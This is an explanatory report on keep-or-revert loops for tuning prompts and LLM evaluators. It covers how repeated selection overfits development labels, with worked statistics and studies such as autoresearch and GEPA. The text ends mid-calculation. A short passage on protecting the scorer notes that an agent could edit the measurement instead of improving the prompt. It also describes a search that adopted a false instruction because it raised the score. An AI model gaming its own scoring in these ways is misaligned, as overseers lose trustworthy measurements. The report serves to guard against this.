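# Keeping or reverting prompt changes by score, and how an evaluator overfits its development labels

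## Prompts, evaluators and the three sets of labelled examples

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. It contains instructions, background information and often a few worked examples. Rewording it changes how the model behaves without retraining, so people who build products on language models spend a lot of time rewording prompts. Many now use a score to decide which changes to keep. They run the prompt on examples with known right answers, change it, run it again, and keep the new version if the score went up. Otherwise, they restore the old one. This procedure is called a keep-or-revert loop, or ratchet, and some people have an AI agent run it. The current version is the incumbent, the changed version is the candidate, and the person or model that suggests changes is the proposer.

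Each decision to keep or revert a change depends on the same examples, so the score can rise while the prompt gets no better on other examples. This is most harmful when the prompt is for an evaluator, because people then use the evaluator to measure other things.

An evaluator, or judge, is a language model with a prompt for grading outputs, usually those of another model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide for engineers, reproduces an evaluator prompt written for the software company Honeycomb, whose assistant turns plain English questions into database queries. The prompt describes the query language, sets out guidelines, and then gives worked examples, each with a user's question, the generated query, a short critique and a verdict of good or bad. One example is marked bad because the user wanted the slowest trace (the record of a single request) and the query returned only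 the longest duration, without the trace it came from. The prompt ends with a new question and query, for which the model must write a critique and then a verdict.

An evaluator's verdict can be wrong. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases of model reasoning. Each classifier judged whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning roughly that it reflected what had actually produced the answer. They agreed on 73.1% of all cases, but on only 56.5% of the 2,034 cases in one category. Wherever they disagreed, one of them was wrong, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

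The evaluator therefore needs labels from a source that people have better reason to trust. Usually the source is an expert who marks each output pass or fail. At Honeycomb the expert was Phillip Carter, who went through a spreadsheet of queries and wrote critiques and verdicts to compare with the evaluator's. After three revisions of the evaluator's prompt, its verdicts agreed with his more than 90% of the time. Labels can also come from events. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) calibrated judges of code changes at Meta against whether tests passed, or whether the change landed or its owners abandoned it.

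Even trusted labels are imperfect. While reading the evaluator's critiques, Carter noticed that some of the expert verdicts on edge cases were inconsistent. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators of 1,994 items had an average agreement of 0.80 with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An evaluator that matched its labels every time would therefore be suspect.

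### What each set may influence

The standard precaution is to split the labelled examples into three sets, each defined by the influence it is allowed to have on the prompt. *AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives engineers a version of the following scheme.

The proposer may read the training examples, study the evaluator's mistakes on them and paste them into the prompt. The score on the development set decides whether a change stays. Many papers call this set the validation set, and Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) call it the selection split in *SkillOpt*, their system for editing written instructions for AI agents. The test set influences no decision, because the team leaves it untouched until the changes have stopped and then runs the final version on it.

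For a language-model judge, Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure, with 10 to 20% for training, 40 to 45% for development and the rest for the test. The development set then has 40 to 90 labels. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* instead splits the samples in two, with 75% for working on the prompt and 25% for the test. Either way, the numbers are small because each label takes an expert's time.

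A development set does not need to appear in the prompt, or even before the proposer's eyes, to shape the result. Suppose a proposer tries two wordings without having seen a single development example, and the loop keeps the one that scores higher. Information about those examples has now entered the prompt, through the choice. Husain and Shankar make this point directly: the evaluator can come to do well on the development set and poorly on new examples even if no development example ever went into its prompt. (They also let developers inspect individual disagreements on that set, which adds to its influence.)

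In *VERSE* (2026), Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a system that rewrites the prompts and tools of a coding agent, using 110 training tasks, 50 validation tasks and 108 test tasks. The language model that proposes edits never sees the content of a validation task, but after every round it receives the validation accuracy and the identifiers of the tasks its latest edit fixed or broke. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that validation accuracy can overstate test accuracy, because validation results both guide the edits and select the final version. Removing the identifiers would reduce how much information leaks from the validation set, but some would still leak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that even an aggregate score carries information if it repeatedly influences which version is kept.

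The term "held-out" can refer to either a development set or a test set. Yang and colleagues accept an edit only if it improves a "held-out validation score", and then report results on "held-out test splits". *SkillSpec* (2026) accepts candidates on a "fixed held-out selection set", and *SAGE* (2026) on a "held-out validation set". These validation and selection sets are development sets, because their examples are kept out of the proposer's training material but are used to decide whether to keep or revert an edit. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) uses "held-out" only for the test set. In one of its runs, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the loop accepted one edit out of 20. The selection score rose from 0.620 to 0.776, while the held-out score fell by 3.22 points.

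Sometimes one figure mixes the two meanings of "held-out". Shahidi and colleagues report a judge's results on 43 held-out code changes, 26 of which came from the set used to select the final prompt. They disclose this and report the other 17 separately, and the gain is similar either way. When a paper gives no such breakdown, the reader has to find out whether the held-out examples were used to make any decisions.

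### Accuracy and its flattering cases

The score in the loop can be any measure of agreement between evaluator and labels, and the choice matters when passes and failures are unequal in number. Take an invented evaluator and 100 labelled outputs, 85 of them passes and 15 failures:

| | Labelled failure | Labelled pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's verdict: failure | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Evaluator's verdict: pass | 5 | 70 | 75 |
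| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Accuracy, also called raw agreement or exact match, is the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the label, which here is (10 + 70)/100, or 80%. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the evaluator labels positive. Husain and Shankar use "positive" to mean that a failure is present, and by that definition the rate here is 10/15, or 67%. The true negative rate is then the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, 70/85, or 82%. Some papers use "positive" to mean a pass, which swaps the two rates.

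An evaluator that passes everything would have an accuracy of 85%, five points higher than this evaluator's. It would catch no failures, so its true positive rate would be 0% and its true negative rate 100%. A loop that kept changes by accuracy alone would accept it as an improvement.

Chance-corrected measures exist to prevent this. They take the observed agreement p_o, subtract the agreement p_e that chance would produce, and divide by the most that could remain:

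(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ only in how they compute p_e. Kappa uses separate failure rates for the evaluator and the labels. The evaluator in the table fails 25% of items and the labels mark 15% as failures, so if the two were unrelated they would agree on "failure" in 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% of cases and on "pass" in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75%. That makes p_e 0.675 and kappa (0.80 − 0.675)/(1 − 0.675), or about 0.38. Scott's pi uses one failure rate, pooled from the verdicts and labels. Of the 200 pooled judgments, 40 (20%) are failures, so p_e is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and pi is 0.375.

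For the evaluator that passes everything, kappa is exactly 0 and pi is −0.08. In one experiment by Shahidi and colleagues, the starting prompt also passed all 85 code changes in the validation split, although 13 were failures, and its pi was also −0.08.

Agreement can remain high after correction for chance. *CheckerBench* (2026) compared a language model's judgements with those of a majority of human annotators on 100 items at each of several stages. At one stage they agreed on 95 items, with 21 joint positives and 74 joint negatives, which works out to a kappa of 0.86. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a much wider gap between raw agreement and kappa when they tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences. Raw agreement ranged from 79 to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance correction probably does not explain the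 whole gap, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer balanced accuracy to kappa. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 75% for the evaluator in the table and 50% for the one that passes everything. They object that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even for an evaluator that does well on that class, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the labels are the truth.

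Their argument rests on what people use evaluators for, which is mostly to estimate how often other models fail. If a model truly fails on a share x of its outputs, the evaluator will report

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the true negative rate. With the rates in the table, a model that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 22.5% of the time, and one that fails 20% of the time appears to fail 27.5%. A real difference of ten points has shrunk to five. The shrinkage factor is TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy rises and falls with it. This seems a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy for choosing an evaluator, though kappa and pi remain common in the papers, and all three expose an evaluator that passes everything.

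### Population performance and sampling error

No measure of agreement removes the uncertainty of having few labels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A team wants to know a prompt's average score over that population, called the population performance, and the score on the sampled questions is only an estimate of it.

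In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST (2026) also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions. It adds that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population. Likewise, a candidate prompt may really be better on these 100 examples but no better in general.

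The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the population performance because of random sampling. For right-or-wrong scores with accuracy p on n examples, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 100 labels, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the population performance could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

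Rates within one class are even less precise. The true positive rate of 67% in the table comes from 15 failures and has a standard error of 12 points.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right (66.7%), but their scores differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 other examples. With 24 examples, the standard error of each score is almost 10 points, so the tie was weak evidence that the prompts were equally good.

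The formula assumes independent examples. Miller points out that questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text, and on the reading test DROP the standard error roughly tripled once the calculation allowed for this. Similarly, 100 labels taken from 20 long conversations may be worth far fewer than 100 independent ones. Running the evaluator several times on each example averages out the model's own randomness, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the set.

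There is a further assumption, and the loop breaks it: that nobody chose the prompt for its score on these same labels.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a company's customer-support assistant must hand certain conversations over to a human, and a team builds an evaluator to judge whether it did so when it should have. The development set holds 100 conversations, which an expert has labelled as 50 passes and 50 failures. This set is slightly larger than Husain and Shankar's proportions would yield, and it meets their advice to have 30 to 50 of each kind. Because the mix is even, an evaluator that passed every conversation would be only 50% accurate, so plain accuracy can serve as the score.

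The first prompt gets 80 of the 100 labelled conversations right, with a standard error of 4 points. An AI agent then proposes one change per round for 50 rounds. The loop keeps a candidate if it gets more of the 100 right than the incumbent and otherwise restores the incumbent, so the same 100 labels are used for all 50 decisions. One extra correct verdict is enough to replace the incumbent, although it adds only one point, a quarter of the standard error. The test set consists of further labelled conversations that neither the agent nor the loop uses.

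## How a keep-or-revert loop works

The loop has six steps:

1. Save the incumbent and its score on the development set.
2. Have the proposer make a change, which produces the candidate.
3. Score the candidate on the same development set.
4. Compare the two scores.
5. If the candidate's score is higher, make it the new incumbent. Otherwise, restore the saved version.
6. Log the change, the score and the decision, and return to step 1.

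Suppose the customer-support evaluator starts with 80 correct verdicts out of 100. The first candidate gets 79, so the loop restores the incumbent. The second gets 81 and becomes the incumbent, so the third needs at least 82. The recorded score can rise but can't fall, hence the name "ratchet".

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a simple version of the loop that changes code rather than a prompt. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and the score measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent may change anything in one file, train.py. It must not change prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and scoring code. The human writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

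Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes, so about 12 fit into an hour and 100 into a night. The agent records its edit as a commit in git, a program that stores successive versions of files. The agent keeps the commit if the score improves and resets the code to the previous commit if the score ties or gets worse. Because the training time is fixed, scores are comparable whatever the agent has changed, but not across different hardware.

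Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is fairly good evidence that the changes together had a real effect, because the loop had never scored the larger model. It is weaker evidence that each change helped, since a few of them could account for the whole speed-up.

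*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a chart from the repository that shows 83 experiments with 15 kept changes. According to its caption, every kept change helped and the agent was right to discard all the others. The loop shows only whether the score went up when the agent tried each change, which isn't enough to establish either claim.

Autoresearch's task is also easier than tuning an evaluator, because its score averages over a large amount of text that needs no labels, whereas the customer-support team has only 100 expert labels.

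### Choosing the rules

People who copy this loop have to decide what to do about ties. Karpathy's version rejects them, which stops the code from filling up with edits that have no measured benefit. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) used a loop modelled on autoresearch to improve a tool that helps coding agents see which software tests their edits could break. It kept ties, on the theory that a neutral edit might make a later improvement possible. After a tie, the edited files stayed in place but the saved "best" version did not change, so if a later edit lowered the score, reverting it would erase the tied edits too.

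Their loop ran for 15 rounds and kept four changes. Two of the four were ties on the main score, the share of bug-fixing tasks solved, so a rule requiring a higher score would have kept only the other two. Ties are common when the development set is small. Theirs had ten tasks, so the score could move only in steps of ten percentage points.

The final version solved 60% of those ten tasks. On 25 other tasks, a coding agent solved 32% with the tool and 24% without it. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the drop from 60% to 32% isn't a reliable measure of overfitting. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that the accepted changes were structural and carried over to the other tasks. The agent solved only two more of the 25 tasks with the tool, which is weak evidence that the changes carried over.

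The designer of a loop must also choose how much to change at once. Alonso and colleagues told their agent to make one focused change per round, so that they could tell from the log which edit moved the score. A single change could still be large, and their most successful edit cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20. Bundling several edits requires only one evaluation, but because the loop keeps or reverts them together, it can keep a bad edit or discard a good one. Some edits help only in combination, though, and a loop that tests them one at a time will reject them all.

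Many loops also have a guard metric, a second measurement that must not get worse even if the main score improves. Alonso and colleagues ran the tool's own unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) before scoring each candidate, and reverted the candidate immediately if any test failed.

The natural guards for an evaluator are the error rates within each class. Suppose the incumbent gets 40 of the 50 passes and 40 of the 50 failures right. A candidate that gets 45 passes and 37 failures right has 82 correct verdicts instead of 80, so the basic loop keeps it, although it misses 13 failures instead of 10. A guard on the true positive rate, here the share of failures caught, would reject it. But the guard is noisy too, because that rate is measured on 50 examples and has a standard error of almost 6 points. If the rule allows no drop, one unlucky verdict can block a candidate that is better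 overall. Some teams therefore allow a margin, or use the statistical acceptance rules covered later.

The alternative to a guard is to combine the measurements into one score. Hoberman did this in *I Ran 60 Autoresearch Experiments on a Production Search Algorithm* for a search engine that finds articles about outdoor activities. The share of the top 12 results that were relevant made up 80% of the score, and how near the top the first relevant result came made up the other 20%. A weighted score allows one part to fall if the other rises enough, and it can also hide where a gain came from. Over 44 rounds the score rose from 0.693 to 0.720 on 20 test searches. More than a third of that rise came from the second component, where only one search still had room to improve.

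### Protecting the scorer

The proposer should not be able to edit the scorer, since changing the measurement is often easier than improving the prompt. Autoresearch protects the scorer's file by instructing the proposer not to modify it. Alonso and colleagues went further by making their evaluation script read-only and computing its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

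When the prompt being revised belongs to an evaluator, it is easy to confuse the evaluator with the scoring used to test it. The agent may rewrite the evaluator's prompt, but it must have no way to change the expert's labels, the selection of conversations, or the code that extracts a verdict from the model's reply and counts the matches. The model behind the evaluator should also stay the same, because a gain from a new model could look like a gain from a new prompt.

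A loop can also hide the deciding score from the proposer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own research procedures. The agents could see a public score, but a private grade determined which rewrites were kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score would have kept them. The examples behind the private grade are still a development set, and repeated selection can overfit them too.

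### What a rollback leaves behind

When a candidate fails, the loop restores the prompt or code to its earlier state. It doesn't restore everything that the failed attempt touched.

Caches are one example. A cache stores the result of an expensive computation under a key, so that the program can look up the result next time instead of repeating the work. After improving the ranking code, Hoberman started a second set of rounds on a prompt with which a language model extracts keywords from each search. The program cached those keywords under a key made from the search text alone, without the prompt. When the agent changed the prompt, the program went on using keywords that the old prompt had produced. The first two new prompts appeared to improve the score, and both improvements vanished when Hoberman cleared the cache. (Hoberman doesn't explain why the score rose instead of staying the same.)

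The same fault could also make the loop score the restored incumbent on a rejected prompt's outputs, if those outputs are still in the cache. The cache key needs to include the input and everything that can change between rounds, namely the prompt, the model and the model's settings.

The proposer's memory also survives a revert. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes a loop in which a coding agent rewrites a program for studying cooperation in simulated games. After a failed round, the loop restores the files on disk, but the agent still receives the edit, scores and verdict from every earlier round, including the failed ones.

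An agent without that history would waste many more rounds. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two proposed code changes would work better, using 366 pairs from the public logs of a system called AutoSOTA. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted only the verdicts that agreed. With no record of past attempts, the models were right 82.8% of the time at the start of a run, but only 56.9% once the loop had accumulated three or more successes. Showing them the outcomes of a few similar past attempts raised the later figure to 83.5%.

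But the history also contains information about the development labels, even from rejected changes. Suppose the customer-support agent adds a rule that every refund request must go to a human, and the score drops from 80 to 74. The loop removes the rule, but the agent has learned that the rule conflicts with the expert's labels, and it may add the opposite rule in the next round. After 50 rounds, the log holds 50 such results. Starting a new agent with an empty memory removes only part of this information, because the incumbent's wording was selected using the same labels.

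### How a ratchet gets stuck

A ratchet stops improving the prompt when no single change the proposer suggests raises the score. Researchers call this point a local optimum, and it can be well short of the best available prompt. Suppose adding a definition of an urgent case lowers the number of correct verdicts by two, adding three worked examples lowers it by one, and adding both raises it by five. The ratchet rejects each edit alone and keeps the pair only if the proposer suggests both at once.

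Something like this seems to have happened to Hoberman. The first 44 rounds, on the ranking code, produced three kept changes, but the next 16, on the keyword prompt, produced no real improvement. Every prompt change that helped searches for places hurt searches for activities. Hoberman's explanation is that those first rounds had fitted the ranking code to the old prompt's keywords, and the code was now frozen. Tuning the code and the prompt together might have avoided the problem, but Hoberman did not try it.

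Proposals also tend to get worse. In the AutoSOTA logs, Ji and Ding found that 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds but only 43% from the sixth round on, while the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. Some of this decline is unavoidable because the loop finds the easy improvements first, but some may come from the proposer. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) gives repetitive proposals and fixation on particular parameters as examples of loop failures. At regular intervals, a language model in its system writes new code for the search procedure to address the failure observed so far.

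Small late gains are especially hard to detect on small development sets. If the remaining real improvements raise the score by only a fraction of a percentage point, 100 labels are too few to distinguish them from changes that do nothing.

Simulated annealing is a classical way out of a local optimum. It always accepts a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one. In the usual version, it accepts a drop of d points with probability

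e^(−d/T)

where T, the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. At T = 2, the search accepts a two-point drop 37% of the time. At T = 0.5, it does so about 2% of the time and is almost a ratchet. In the example above, annealing could accept the definition at a loss of two verdicts, then add the worked examples and come out five ahead.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses annealing as one of five methods for updating the prompts of language-model judges. The annealing method searches for a good set of worked examples to put in the prompt, adding, removing or replacing one example at each step.

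Annealing probably doesn't help much when a language model proposes the changes. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared acceptance rules on a task of tuning XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning program, and found that keeping only improvements worked well. It argues that annealing compensates for blind proposals, whereas a language model already has a good idea of what to try. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) reports little practical benefit from annealing in a search for ways to pack hexagons. High temperatures prevented the search from refining its solutions, and low ones barely helped it escape local optima. These results justify starting with a ratchet, the simpler rule, but neither comes from tuning prompts, so they don't show that a ratchet is good enough for that task.

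### GEPA and searches that keep several candidates

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to keep more than one version. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind for prompts, Genetic-Pareto (GEPA). The method divides its labelled examples into a feedback set, which the proposer may read, and a scoring set, which this report calls a development set. It also keeps a pool of prompts, which at first holds only the original.

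In each round, GEPA picks one prompt from the pool as the parent and runs it on a small batch of feedback examples. The default batch size is three in DSPy, a programming framework that includes GEPA. A language model reads the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same batch. According to GEPA's *How it works*, GEPA discards the new prompt unless its total score is strictly higher than its parent's. Otherwise, GEPA scores it on the whole development set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the development set.

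The small batch saves money because a bad rewrite can be rejected after a few evaluations instead of a few hundred, though Agrawal and colleagues report that scoring on the development set still consumed most of their budget. The small batch is also a weak filter. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 rewrites that had beaten their parents on three examples, from 60 runs of GEPA and several variants. On the full development set, 233 of them beat their parents, 54 tied and 171 did worse. The correlation between the gain on three examples and the gain on the full set was 0.08. Chen and colleagues did not score the rewrites that failed the filter, so we can't tell how much worse those were.

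In GEPA, accepting a poor rewrite at this stage does little harm, because the rewrite only joins the pool and gets a fuller score. A ratchet that replaced its incumbent based on three examples would not have this protection. If its candidates resembled these, about half the changes it kept would fail to improve on the version they replaced, even on the development set.

GEPA's other distinctive feature is how it picks the parent. For each development example, it notes the best score that any prompt in the pool has achieved and which prompts achieved it. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks at random among those left, with chances proportional to the number of examples on which each has the best score. This is Pareto selection, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Here is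 an invented pool of three prompts, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

GEPA drops C because A dominates it. A has the best score on four examples and B on three, so GEPA rewrites A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. A ratchet would work only from A and would lose whatever B does that gets example 5 right.

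Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, changing only how the search chose which prompt to rewrite. Always rewriting the top-scoring prompt, which is close to what a ratchet does, raised the average test score by 6.05 points over the starting prompt. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of top candidates (here four), raised it by 5.11 points, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.44. In the run they illustrate, the search that always rewrote the best prompt found one improvement early and used the rest of its budget without finding another. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, that search finished at 30.44, below the starting prompt's 36.90.

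This is the clearest evidence here that a keep-or-revert loop can be a poor way to search for prompts. It comes from one small model, and the size of the advantage may differ on other models. Kleinkop and colleagues compared GEPA with four other methods for updating judges and found that no method was best in every setting.

A pool also leaves the search at least as dependent on the development labels, and possibly more so, because GEPA uses the result on each example to choose what to rewrite next, then uses the same examples to choose the winner. Experiments have found overfitting in GEPA too.

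### Blocking bad changes or finding good ones

A keep-or-revert rule could help by stopping harmful changes from replacing a good prompt, or by letting the proposer make many attempts and keep the best one. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) called the first effect regression avoidance and the second prompt discovery, and tried to separate them in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

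Melcer and colleagues mainly studied a family of methods that treat written criticism as a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how to adjust a model's numerical parameters to reduce its error. In the textual version, a language model criticises an answer, infers what was wrong with the prompt, and rewrites the prompt. Some of these methods always adopt the new prompt, which the researchers call naive selection. In validated selection, the method generates one or more variants, scores them on a development set, and adopts the best one only if it beats the current prompt. With a single variant per round, validated selection is the keep-or-revert loop.

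The first experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles called Web of Lies. Each run had ten rounds, with 30 training and 50 development questions. Across eight configurations on each of the three datasets, validation did not significantly improve test accuracy. This is only weak evidence that validation doesn't help, since each comparison had only an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect.

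Validation did improve one other configuration on Web of Lies. In it, a language-model critic graded each answer from 0 to 100, and the prompt writer saw the critic's comments instead of the correct answer. Melcer and colleagues repeated this configuration with 40 naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of variants from one to five.

Trying five variants per round clearly beat naive selection (p = 0.0014, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 700 tries if the methods were equally good). Trying one variant per round, and reverting it if it did worse, did not clearly beat naive selection (p = 0.44). Test accuracy tended to rise with the number of variants, though the correlation was modest (0.246 on a scale from −1 to 1). In this configuration, most of the benefit seems to have come from trying more candidates.

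Reverting may still be useful. The comparison had an 83% chance of detecting a large effect but could easily have missed a smaller one, and it covered only one model on one kind of puzzle. Melcer and colleagues also point to some 100-round runs that improved little after the first ten rounds. There were plenty of chances to find a better prompt in those runs, so harmful changes may have been holding them back.

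Such a search can discover a false instruction that raises accuracy. The Web of Lies puzzles ask whether each of three people is telling the truth, and sometimes the correct answer is "unknown". One of the best prompts for them included the false instruction that the puzzles always have definite answers, which arose after the critic wrongly marked down an "unknown". The instruction raised test accuracy because "unknown" was rarely correct and the model used it too often. It improves the score on a separate test set just as it does on the development set when both have the same mix of answers. An evaluator's prompt could likewise score higher by exaggerating how rare failures are.

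When the priority is finding better prompts, a loop can score more candidates per round. Kleinkop and colleagues do this for judges with a method called Rubric Synthesis. A language model writes 12 new scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. The method tries all 12 and the unchanged prompt on one batch of development examples, then keeps whichever scores highest.

Testing more candidates also raises the chance that one scores well by luck. Melcer and colleagues tested five variants in each of ten rounds, so they compared 50 candidates on the same 50 development questions. A loop with one variant per round would have compared ten.

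## Why the score can rise when nothing has improved

Suppose that none of the 50 changes to the customer-support evaluator affects its accuracy, which stays at 80% across the whole population of conversations. The recorded score on the 100 labelled conversations will still almost certainly rise, because the loop keeps changes that score higher by chance and reverts the rest. Each kept change is a false commit, meaning that it doesn't improve population performance. The optimism gap is the improvement measured on the development set minus the improvement on fresh data.

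*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false commits to selection, repeated testing and adaptive reuse. Selection means picking the best of several candidates in a round, which favours those that scored well by luck on these labels. Repeated testing gives worthless changes another chance to score well by luck in every round. Adaptive reuse means that the proposer builds later candidates from earlier results on the same labels, so the candidates already contain information about the labels used to score them. Fresh labels in every round would remove only adaptive reuse, and selection and repeated testing would still cause false commits.

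### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose the agent writes 50 candidates at once, and the team scores them all on the same 100 conversations and keeps the top one. Each candidate has a true accuracy of 80%, so its score is 80 plus some luck. The luck is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of each score.

Measure the luck in standard errors. The chance that one candidate's luck is below x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. If the candidates are independent, the chance that all k of them are below x is Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest, whose average is

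∫ x · k · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula that also covers the second highest, the third highest and so on. For 50 candidates the integral has to be worked out numerically. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* lists 4.498 standard deviations as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 50 draws. By symmetry, the highest is half that distance above the mean, or 2.249.

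So the best of 50 equally good candidates scores about 2.25 × 4 = 9 points too high, and an evaluator that is 80% accurate appears to be 89% accurate. (The normal curve is an approximation. Counting whole verdicts gives 88.5%.)

| Candidates scored | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.3% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.7% |
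| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 89.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.0% |

Testing 10 candidates inflates the best score two thirds as much as testing 50. Adding labels reduces this inflation, but slowly. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2 points, and the best of 50 candidates still scores 4.5 points too high.

The calculation treats each candidate as a completely new prompt, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the others. An agent that rewords one sentence will get mostly the same verdicts as before. Suppose each edit changes 10% of the verdicts. Since a verdict is either pass or fail, every changed verdict turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Such a conversation is a discordant pair, an example that exactly one of incumbent and candidate gets right. If the edit is worthless, the two directions are equally likely. The difference between candidate and incumbent on one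 conversation is then +1 with probability 0.05, −1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, which has a variance of 0.10. Over 100 conversations, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10/100) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

This is the paired standard error, because it compares two versions on the same examples. For two unrelated prompts that are each 80% accurate, it would be 5.7 points. The best of 50 small edits therefore beats the incumbent by about 2.25 × 3.2, or 7 points, and appears to be 87% accurate. (The 50 differences share one incumbent, so they aren't quite independent. Allowing for that gives 6.5 points.)

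Both results assume that the candidates' luck is independent. If all 50 gave identical verdicts, picking the best would not inflate the score. If the agent had only five ideas and wrote ten near-copies of each, the inflation would be closer to the 4.7 points for five candidates than to the 9 points for 50. Mania, Miller and colleagues proved in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that similarity limits overfitting in this way. They also found that models built for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, agree with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Accounting for this made their guarantee about four times better, and they think it helps explain why popular benchmarks have survived years of reuse. Edits to one prompt by one language model are probably at least as similar, so 9 points is a high estimate for candidates written without feedback.

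Candidates also differ in real quality, so the winner is usually both better than average and lucky. Suppose the true accuracies of 50 new prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%, and scoring them on 100 labels adds random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, and the best one is about 10 points above average. On average, 2²/(2² + 4²), or one fifth, of that lead is real, so about 2 points are real and 8 are luck. With 1,600 labels, the standard error would be 1 point, and the winner would lead by about 5 points, 4 of them real. Picking the top scorer is still sensible with 100 labels, since it gains about 2 points on average, but its score is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

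Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect after real prompt searches in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They ran two search methods on 11 open-weight models, using maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, then scored each search's shortlist on a separate pool of questions. On that pool, the winner scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Much of this gap isn't luck, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted average of the whole shortlist, and a winner that is truly better than the rest also exceeds it.

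For a cleaner comparison, they also picked the winner on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the result over ten random splits. The winner chosen the ordinary way scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. Not all of that difference is luck, because choosing with half the questions sometimes picks a worse prompt. In their simulations, the winner's score became more inflated as the number of candidates grew, which is consistent with the table above.

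### Testing over many rounds

The customer-support loop scores only one candidate per round, so there is no choice within a round. A worthless edit can still win. Suppose it produces exactly ten discordant pairs. It beats the incumbent if it gets at least six of the ten right, and each is a fair coin flip, so the probability is

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.377.

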